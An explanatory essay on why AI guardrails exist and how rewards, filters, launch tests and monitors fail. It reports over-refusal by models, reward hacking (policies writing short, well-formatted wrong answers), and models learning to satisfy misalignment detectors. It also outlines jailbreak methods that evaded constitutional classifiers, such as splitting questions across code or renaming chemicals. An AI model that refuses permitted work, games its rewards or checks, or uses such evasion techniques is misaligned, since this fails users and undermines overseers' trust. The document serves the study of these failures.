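This is a very clear example of a guardrail that exists because of a faulty reward. Nobody was misusing the model, and no law required the guardrail. The audit compared answers to the same problems and identified one reward that favoured the unwanted ones. That is better evidence about the cause than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o. The harm was slight, though, and the permanent remedy was to correct the reward and the data. OpenAI needed the instruction only because it could not retrain GPT-5.5 in time.

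### Tests that can block a launch

Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI already had tests that could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress and did not directly block a launch. A change in the model's personality could therefore pass if average results were good.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly or when A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early phase in which some users could try a model and comment on it. Volunteers may not resemble other users, so the early phase could miss problems that affect less experienced people.

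Launch tests catch only failures that somebody has thought to look for and that occur often enough to show up. If a test finds no failures in n independent conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 conversations, that limit is about one in 1,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would affect half a million people each week. No launch test looked for the GPT-4o problem, which was common enough that a much smaller test would probably have found it.

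Intensive testing has limits even when the developer knows what to look for. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations that spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Within three days of the launch, the US government knew of a bypass that researchers at Amazon had found. Anthropic described the bypass as minor, but the testing had not prevented it.

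These tests delay releases, and false alarms hold back some good updates. Blocking launches on testers' impressions makes false alarms more likely, because experts can dislike a change that would benefit most users. After GPT-4o, OpenAI judged this to be a smaller risk than releasing a bad update.

### Published specifications and system prompts

A behaviour specification is a developer's statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's, called the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update. The rule did not prevent the failure because no launch test measured whether the model followed it. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" without strong tests.

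The specification was still useful because it gave testers a standard other than popularity to judge the model by, and it let OpenAI call the new behaviour a mistake even though the A/B test had gone well. Without a written standard, a developer whose users like a flattering model would find it harder to say what was wrong with it. A specification takes more work to apply than to publish, because someone has to turn each rule into examples and decide what the rule means in cases its writers didn't foresee.

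System prompts are the fastest guardrail to change, as the Sunday-night fix to GPT-4o showed. A developer can edit the text and apply it to every new conversation without retraining the model. But the learned behaviour remains, and the model may not follow the prompt every time. Codex users can bring back the model's mentions of goblins by running a short command, published by OpenAI, that deletes the lines of the prompt that suppress them.

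The wording of a system prompt can also show what training got wrong. A day before OpenAI explained why its model kept mentioning goblins, the business professor Ethan Mollick reasoned that developers keep system prompts as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the ban. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the remark. He was right, but the inference works only for prohibitions with no other plausible purpose. A ban on medical advice could reflect a faulty reward, legal caution or both.

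### Filters on requests and answers

Many chat products pass each request, each answer or both through a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels the content as acceptable or not. Meta's Llama Guard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard are well-known open examples. If the classifier flags the content, the user typically gets a standard refusal.

In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these filters on about 8,800 requests, roughly a third of which were harmful. The last column below applies the filters' accuracy figures to an imaginary product that receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

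| Filter | Harmful requests recognised | Harmless requests recognised | Harmless requests blocked, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 57% | about 4,250 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94% | 64% | about 3,530 |
| WildGuard | 89% | 92% | about 820 |

Even WildGuard would block about nine harmless requests for every harmful one, because harmless requests are much more common. A filter should make fewer mistakes in a real product, since ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than a test set. But a filter that looks accurate in a balanced test can still be unusable.

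A filter can also enforce different rules from the ones the developer chose. Huang and colleagues give the example of a creative-writing assistant behind a filter tuned to refuse as much as possible, which blocks stories that the assistant's own specification allows. They propose that the filter advise the model instead. The filter labels each request as harmful or harmless and gives a short reason. If it labels a request harmful, the system puts a warning in front of the request, and the model then answers under its usual rules. The advice takes less than 5% of the main model's computing power. This approach seems to suit borderline requests, but it offers less protection when an attacker has found a way to make the model misbehave, because the model still makes the final decision.

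Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are stricter and have a narrower purpose, mainly to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write a constitution, a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow college chemistry homework but block instructions for making certain banned chemicals. A language model then generates training examples from the rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. That version also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

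The first version used separate classifiers for requests and answers, and attackers exploited the separation. They scattered a forbidden question across pieces of computer code and told the model to reassemble it, or had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a replacement that reads the request and answer together. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute, so the researchers added a less compute-intensive first stage to select which exchanges to examine more closely.

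In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe. It takes the numbers that the main model computes anyway while writing, which researchers call activations, and calculates

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, and w and b are weights learned from labelled conversations. During training, the researchers averaged the score before σ is applied over 16 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), so that one alarming word would not condemn a harmless answer. By their estimate, a probe of this kind on an open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. If the probe is suspicious, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores decides.

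Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system with eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
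| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, and Anthropic puts the final version's overhead at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in security is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert attackers outside the paid programme also found universal ways to defeat the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

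The final version's refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the system scored without blocking anything. Out of every million requests, the probe would have passed 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 500. Some of those 500 were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless requests refused was, if anything, lower. The often-quoted fall of 87% is measured from the original 0.38%, and the fall is about a third when measured from the last-generation system in the table, which the researchers built themselves.

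Those low rates depend on a narrow target. For Fable 5, Anthropic wanted the safeguards to cover cybersecurity and most of biology, and this hurt users much more. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, meaning they were sent to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 dropped from 93% and second place to 56% and 94th place with the safeguards in place. On an independent benchmark of tasks for agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% where the safeguards had handed the work to Claude Opus 4.8.

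In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained it, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the biology blocks, which had reflected the classifier's imprecision and the company's caution, without changing what the main model had learned.

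### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring catches problems that nobody predicted, but only after they reach users. Some people used the flattering GPT-4o for four or five days. In the goblin case, a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a wider check of verbal habits. The first figures did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not trace the cause until months later.

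A rollback needs no diagnosis, so it is especially useful when something is clearly wrong and nobody knows why. But it removes the whole update. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o also contained work on memory and fresher data, and users lost any benefit from those changes along with the flattery. A rollback also brings back any faults in the earlier model. OpenAI could not have solved the goblin problem by going back one version, because GPT-5.4 had the same habit.

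### One model with two sets of safeguards

The GPT-4o and goblin cases support the claim that models need limits separate from the reward score because the score doesn't fully match the wanted behaviour. Anthropic's June 2026 releases suggest that many of the most restrictive limits have a different cause.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong filters, and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The filters differ because the users differ. Any gap between the reward and the wanted behaviour in the shared model would be the same in both products, so it can't explain the difference in filters.

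Users' identity matters because harmful and legitimate requests can have exactly the same wording. A security tester hired by a company to break into its network does much of what a criminal would do. According to Anthropic's description of its cybersecurity filters, the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Similarly, in biology, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. The reward model has no access to the user's purpose, and more preference data wouldn't provide it.

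When intent is uncertain, the right policy depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, H the harm of answering a malicious request and B the loss from blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is better on average when

p · H > (1 − p) · B, or p > B / (B + H)

If answering a malicious request would be 9,999 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the developer should block any request with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being malicious. Of the requests right at that threshold, 9,999 in every 10,000 would be harmless. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model makes blocking a legitimate request less harmful, since the user still gets an answer, and so justifies blocking even more requests. Anthropic describes a similar policy. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, calls this a safety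 margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Even a model trained with a perfect reward would need a filter, because its training to refuse dangerous requests would not carry over to every possible prompt. The model learns from the reward how to act in the situations it meets in training, so attackers try to create situations it has never met. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers, which shows how easily attackers could find prompts that work.

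Knowing more about the user helps more directly. Anthropic has begun to use signals of an account's trustworthiness when it filters requests to its Opus models, so it should block fewer legitimate requests. Whether to block a request can also depend on what other companies have released. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that no other widely available model could find, but it prefers to let the model find flaws that many models can find, because this helps defenders. An answer that is too dangerous to give today might therefore be acceptable next year, even if its quality stays the same.

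### Law, business rules, permission and old habits

On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass, the US government placed export controls on both models that barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The suspension had little to do with how the models answered ordinary users. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

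Some limits protect the developer's position. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the Fable models, including the latest version, 5.2, block attempts to extract their reasoning and don't pass such requests to another model. They also divert some requests for help developing advanced language models. Anthropic classes these blocks as safeguards, but they don't correct a poor answer, since a response that revealed the model's reasoning might be what the user wanted.

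Rules specific to one business, such as a bank's ban on investment advice, are a less clear-cut case. If training rewards a model for following the system prompt, the bank's rule supplies information that the reward depends on, rather than overriding the reward. The bank would still have to write the rule, but with a perfect reward it would not need a filter to check that the model had obeyed.

Permission is a separate issue because it concerns who has the right to decide. Suppose a coding agent fixes a double-charging bug in an online shop and correctly works out that the shop owes refunds to 340 customers. Sending the refunds might be right, but the owner may still want to approve them first, perhaps to check the cash in the account or to write to the customers. A good reward could teach the agent to ask. If the payment system blocks every refund until it is approved, the shop does not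 have to rely on the agent having learned to do so.

Habits from a model's original training text can also survive a perfect reward because of the KL penalty. Suppose a model uses an irritating phrase in 10% of its answers, and a perfect reward deducts 0.1 points for it. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, training divides the odds of the phrase by e, or about 2.7, and the phrase still appears in about 4% of answers. Only a much larger deduction or a weaker penalty would get rid of it. The penalty exists because real rewards are faulty, so a developer who had a perfect reward could drop the penalty and train for longer. A habit can also pass from one model to the next through fine-tuning data before any reward is applied, as the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples show.

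### Which guardrails a perfect reward would leave

A reward that scored every response exactly as the developer would, given the same prompt and response, would have very different effects on the limits described above.

| Guardrail | Main reason for it | With a perfect reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy test before launch | User feedback can reward agreement | Should rarely find anything |
| Instruction against goblins | A personality reward favoured them | Unnecessary, given clean data |
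| Biology and cybersecurity filters | Some users have harmful aims that the prompt doesn't reveal | Still needed |
| Suspension under export controls | A government order | Still needed |
| A bank's rule in the system prompt | One business's requirements | Still needed, as information |
| Approval before an agent spends money | The owner has the right to decide | Still needed where mistakes are costly |

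The reward gap explains most of the limits on tone, honesty and other everyday behaviour, but few of the limits on dangerous knowledge. It may still add to the need for limits on dangerous knowledge, because if training makes a model too agreeable, users can probably talk it into harmful answers more easily. These cases don't show how much more easily.

Safety training complicates the division, because much of it uses RLHF. Lambert notes that RLHF was central to teaching early chat models to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. A developer who rewards refusals builds a guardrail into the proxy itself, as Dai and colleagues did with their separate cost model. OpenAI's primary reward signal also acted as a guardrail, limiting sycophancy until other signals outweighed it. So a limit built in during training can still be effective, provided it is based on something other than the score it is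 meant to restrain. But it can also fail like any other learned score, as Llama 2 Chat's needless refusals showed.

Developers would still need launch tests and monitoring even if the reward were perfect, because nobody could tell that it was. The score can rise smoothly during training even when the reward is badly flawed. Developers would have to compare the model's behaviour with other evidence of what people want, and keep doing so after release, because users bring new requests and change their minds about what they find acceptable.

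## How guardrails become new optimisation targets

A guardrail usually relies on a measurement, which is often another proxy. A safety score estimates whether an exchange looks harmful. A length penalty counts tokens because there is no way to count wasted words. If training rewards the policy for satisfying a guardrail, the guardrail becomes part of the proxy objective, and Goodhart's law applies to it too. A weaker form of this happens when a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on a particular test.

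### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In the best-known example, Llama 2 Chat responded to the question about killing a Linux process by saying it could not explain how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". The full answer, which Lambert reproduces in his textbook, goes on to recommend tools for managing processes, including the kill command. Later in 2023, Claude 2.1 refused to answer a similar question about stopping Python programs on a server.

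Lambert attributes such refusals to models giving too much weight to single words like "kill". Suppose 95% of the requests containing that word in a developer's safety data are harmful. A policy that refuses all of them is right 95% of the time in training. But if most people who use the word in the product are programmers asking how to stop a process, the same policy would wrongly refuse most of the requests that contain it.

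Many people blamed "too much RLHF", but Lambert thinks this explanation overlooks the team's data guidelines. System prompts and filters also played a part, and a finished model can differ from what its developers intended. Lambert recommends changing the training data and warns that the habit can be much harder to remove after post-training.

His correction is fair, but guidelines and optimisation both matter. Guidelines influence which answers score well, and optimisation determines how far the policy moves towards those answers. Bai's policies, for example, went much too far towards harmlessness.

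Researchers responded with tests made of safe prompts that sound unsafe. XSTest was the first well-known one, and OR-Bench followed with more prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, and a language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses with either refusal label. A model that answered every request, including dangerous ones, would score a perfect zero, so the rate means little without a matching test on harmful prompts.

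According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models have nearly saturated the classic over-refusal tests, but over-refusal rates are still high on newer tests in other areas. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.7%, although this part of the benchmark has only 12 prompts, each asked five times. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused fewer than 1% of all the prompts, including the riskier ones, so they may simply be too permissive. Refusals also depended heavily on how the prompts were framed. Under one alternative framing, Nova Pro's rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7%.

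*AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept audio, using queries that seem harmful but aren't. Gemini-2.5 refused 66.2% of them on average and Qwen3-Omni 48.8%. All the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background.

Developers have probably fixed much of the problem for ordinary written requests. The high rates elsewhere suggest that they fixed it mainly for the kinds of requests the established tests cover, as one would expect if those tests had become targets. But Anthropic may have chosen to block some harmless biology questions as a safety margin, as it later did with Fable 5. In that case, the biology refusals reflect a policy decision rather than a misreading of the prompt.

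Filters can go wrong in the same way during training. Huang and colleagues first trained their filter, which advises a model instead of blocking requests, by imitation, but heavy imitation training made it flag too many harmless requests. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations that shared keywords with a reference explanation. The filter could earn a high score by labelling a request harmful and then explaining why it was harmless. They replaced the keyword reward with a language-model judge that checks whether the label is correct and whether the explanation agrees with it.

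### When one bias replaces another

A length penalty is an obvious remedy for a reward model that overrates long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests what else changes when a developer adds one. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, for 600 steps against a public 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each response's score and ran each setting with four random seeds.

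| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. On open-ended factual questions, however, the strongest penalty cut accuracy by 15 percentage points. Accuracy and confidence stayed about the same after RLHF without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. The model also became worse at recognising its own mistakes. Given one of its right answers and one of its wrong ones, it stated higher confidence in the right one about 72% of the time without the penalty, but only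 65% with the strongest penalty.

The model was more overconfident with the strongest penalty than without one, mainly because it was wrong more often. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strongest penalty. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

The researchers think that the penalty discourages hedging. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so the strongest penalty subtracts about 0.7 points for it, on top of whatever the reward model deducts for doubt. They did not test this directly, and this explanation accounts for the higher confidence better than the lower accuracy. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the effects of the milder penalty were too small to be sure of with four seeds.

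Reward bias substitution occurs when removing one error from a reward leaves the optimisation pressure in place, and the policy moves towards another error. In an experiment by Miao and colleagues, policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training. The remaining problem was over-cautious refusals, although nobody measured whether the penalty had made these more common.

Developers often check a correction on a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such check can reliably predict what happens after training. A simplified version of the proof has three features of a response, length, confidence and quality, each with a variance of one under the reference policy. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The faulty reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. Under the idealised formula for training with a KL penalty of weight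 λ, the correction changes the trained policy's averages by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / λ

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / λ

Both correlations are those among the reference policy's own responses. The table shows four possible reference policies with λ = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
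|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same fixed test responses, so any score computed on them does not vary between cases, even if the developer knows each response's true quality. In this model, penalising length makes a policy more confident only if its longer responses tend to be less confident, a pattern that hedging would produce.

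The researchers found a similar gap in a published method for correcting length bias. Across five reward models, the method cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled responses to all prompts. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A second method, which removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal representations, improved results on general prompts for four of the five models. Correcting a bias therefore risks substitution but does not always cause it.

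Their remedy is to optimise a policy against the corrected reward, by best-of-n or a short training run, and examine that policy's own responses. Developers should measure correctness and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, even if they meant to change only one of them. They should also repeat the test with a second reference policy from a different model family, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another. None of the 30 published works the researchers surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded in this sense. Even this fuller test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

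A model can also learn to meet a limit at the expense of the main goal when the limit is easier to satisfy. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and staying within a length limit. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers.

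Those answers earned 2 points, and a correct answer that met both limits would have earned 3, so the reward still ranked the best behaviour first. Training got stuck because the policy produced too few correct answers to learn from. Yuan and colleagues addressed this by giving more weight during training to whichever reward was lagging. One model's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 56% before training, 38% after training with fixed weights and 61% with adaptive ones, though the adaptive version broke the format and length rules more often. The failure is not inevitable, since a second model that was much weaker at the start improved even with fixed weights.

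### Does the cycle of exploits and repairs end?

Developers who find an exploit usually repair the reward and train again. The policy then adapts to the repair, and the developers have to respond to the new policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls this cycle evaluator–policy co-adaptation. Wahi distinguishes it from ordinary over-optimisation, in which the policy changes but the evaluator stays the same.

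Some evidence suggests that the cycle can stabilise. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained reward models over several rounds in a simulated setting. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. The result depended on how they set up each round, since with some ways of choosing the starting policy, the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The formula Gao and colleagues derived for repeated rounds implies diminishing returns, since going from ten rounds to twenty over the same total distance would add only as much as going from one to two.

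Repeated repair also helped in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), where an attacker model looked for ways to exploit a rubric and another process rewrote it. Adding repair rounds raised accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%. But after the first repair, the attacker found new exploits in 247 of 293 cases (84%), which a second round then patched. Two rounds are too few to show whether the exploits were running out. If the attacker kept succeeding 84% of the time, it would take about 14 repairs to cut the number of exploitable cases to below a tenth of the original.

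The repairs were also incomplete in another part of the same run. Among 2,796 tasks whose first rubric the attacker had beaten, the honest answer scored higher than the exploit on 0.1% before repair and on 33% afterwards. On the other two-thirds, the exploit still scored at least as high as the honest answer.

The strongest evidence that the cycle of patching and exploitation continues comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which simulates how societies close loopholes in their rules. Researchers ran five environments for 100 rounds, adding a patch whenever the model exploited a loophole. The model kept finding new loopholes, but in most environments its best score came early, so the most it could gain from them apparently levelled off. Many patches banned the wording of an exploit but left the mechanism intact, so later outputs used the same trick in a less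 obvious form.

Repairs can introduce new faults in the reward. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block an exploit also rejected the known correct solution, which is the coding equivalent of over-refusal. Training on those tests would penalise correct solutions, and the policy would have to find some other way to pass. Developers can easily catch the problem by running each new test on a known correct solution, but only for tasks that have one.

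Whether the cycle converges seems to depend mostly on what each repair does. A patch that removes the cause of an exploit, such as a writable file that holds the reward, closes off every version of it. Fresh human comparisons add information that the old reward model lacked. A patch that only describes the latest exploit neither removes the cause nor adds such information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also warns that a policy and an evaluator that learn only from each other can settle on a shared mistake. The cycle would then appear to have converged, because neither would flag any more problems.

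Developers also have to decide when to stop looking for exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a cycle for strengthening automatic checks before training. An attacker that can read the checking code tries to pass without doing the task, a judge confirms that it cheated, and a fixer repairs the check. The cycle stops when its budget runs out or when it meets an earlier condition, such as the attacker failing within its allowed number of attempts. Stopping therefore shows that this attacker did not find another exploit within these limits. A more capable policy, or one that trains for longer, might still find one.

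### Limits inside and outside the reward

A guardrail is inside the reward if it changes the score that the policy trains on, as a length penalty does. Tests run on the finished model and permission systems that block certain actions are outside it. Developers often use both kinds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a guardrail inside the reward, a language model that inspected code that had passed its tests and gave zero reward to anything it judged to be a hack. The developers also graded each solution in a separate environment, so that the policy could not tamper with the grading, and removed later changes from the project histories. Other judges searched groups of attempts for suspicious successes to help the developers diagnose faulty tasks.

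Training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the policy learns to satisfy it as well as, or instead of, behaving as the developer wants. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* explains why a test keeps more of its value if developers use it only to accept or reject finished models. In its scenario, 90% of the available ideas for training a model produce a misaligned one, meaning a model with aims that its developers don't want. Suppose that 90% of aligned models pass a test and only 10% of misaligned ones do. If developers try ideas until a model passes, the chance that it is aligned is

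(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If they instead train every model until it passes, they learn nothing from a pass, and the chance stays at 10%. The post compares this with looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a phrase. Someone who can do it on the spot probably speaks French. If a poster announces the phrase and a large prize in advance, people will look up the answer.

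A held-out test still can't make up for having few aligned models among the candidates, as the post acknowledges. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Choosing among finished models also puts much less optimisation pressure on a test than training does. By the formula for best-of-n, picking the best of 20 models amounts to at most about 2 nats of selection, whereas a training run can adjust the policy to a score thousands of times. But developers can optimise against a test by hand without meaning to, even if it isn't part of the reward. This happens when a model fails and they add training examples that resemble the test, then run it again. A public benchmark similarly becomes less informative when many teams tune their models to it.

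If a developer keeps a good measure out of training, the policy can't learn from it. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some proxies are more useful in training and others when held back for testing. A developer with one reliable measure of sycophancy could use it to reduce sycophancy or to test for it, but training on the measure makes it a weaker test. The reply also notes that training and test measures are hard to separate fully, because almost anything worth testing correlates with something already in the training objective. A sensible compromise is to train on one measure and test with another that has different errors. The developer then needs two measures, and a failure that appears only in the final test may mean retraining the model.

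Hard limits on permissions also last longer, because they don't depend on estimating whether an action is a good idea. If a payment system refuses to send money without the owner's approval, the agent can't change that rule by rewording its request. It can get around the rule only through a flaw in the system or by influencing the person who approves. However, the limit blocks good actions along with bad ones, and an owner who spent one minute on each of the 340 refunds from the earlier example would need almost six hours.

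Human reviewers can apply judgement that no score captures, but they have biases too. If a developer rewards an agent for getting its requests approved, approval becomes a proxy for soundness, and the agent may learn to make its requests persuasive instead of sound. Reviewers are harder to exploit when their decisions aren't used in training, but then the agent doesn't learn from its mistakes, and the reviewers have to keep catching them.

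Safeguards on released models still face some of the pressure behind Goodhart's law. Users who want forbidden answers search for prompts that get past a filter, and developers retrain models on conversations that the filter has shaped. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* therefore goes too far in describing these safeguards as entirely free from that pressure. The pressure comes from fewer directions and usually more slowly, so the safeguards stay useful for longer, but they still need checking.

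### What "evolving toward needing constraints" means

The phrase suggests that a model changes by itself until someone has to restrain it. A more precise version is about training. Let Q(t) be the model's true quality after an amount t of optimisation pressure on a particular proxy, including any guardrails inside the reward. The training process needs a constraint at t if

Q(s) > Q(t) for some s < t

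In that case, stopping at s would have produced a better model. The process comes to need constraints if this is false at first and becomes true as t increases.

This claim concerns one proxy, one starting policy and one way of optimising. It is false, for example, for a proxy whose only fault is independent, normally distributed noise. The turning point may also come sooner for a more capable policy, as it did in Raychev's story-writing experiment when the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. A model with fixed weights does not evolve in this sense, although its users and their requests still change.

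The number of guardrails does not have to keep growing. When OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, it also removed the reason for an instruction against them in later models. But a developer who repairs a fault by adding another term to the reward creates a new proxy with its own curve Q(t). The old peak does not show where the new one lies, so the developer has to measure quality again to find it.
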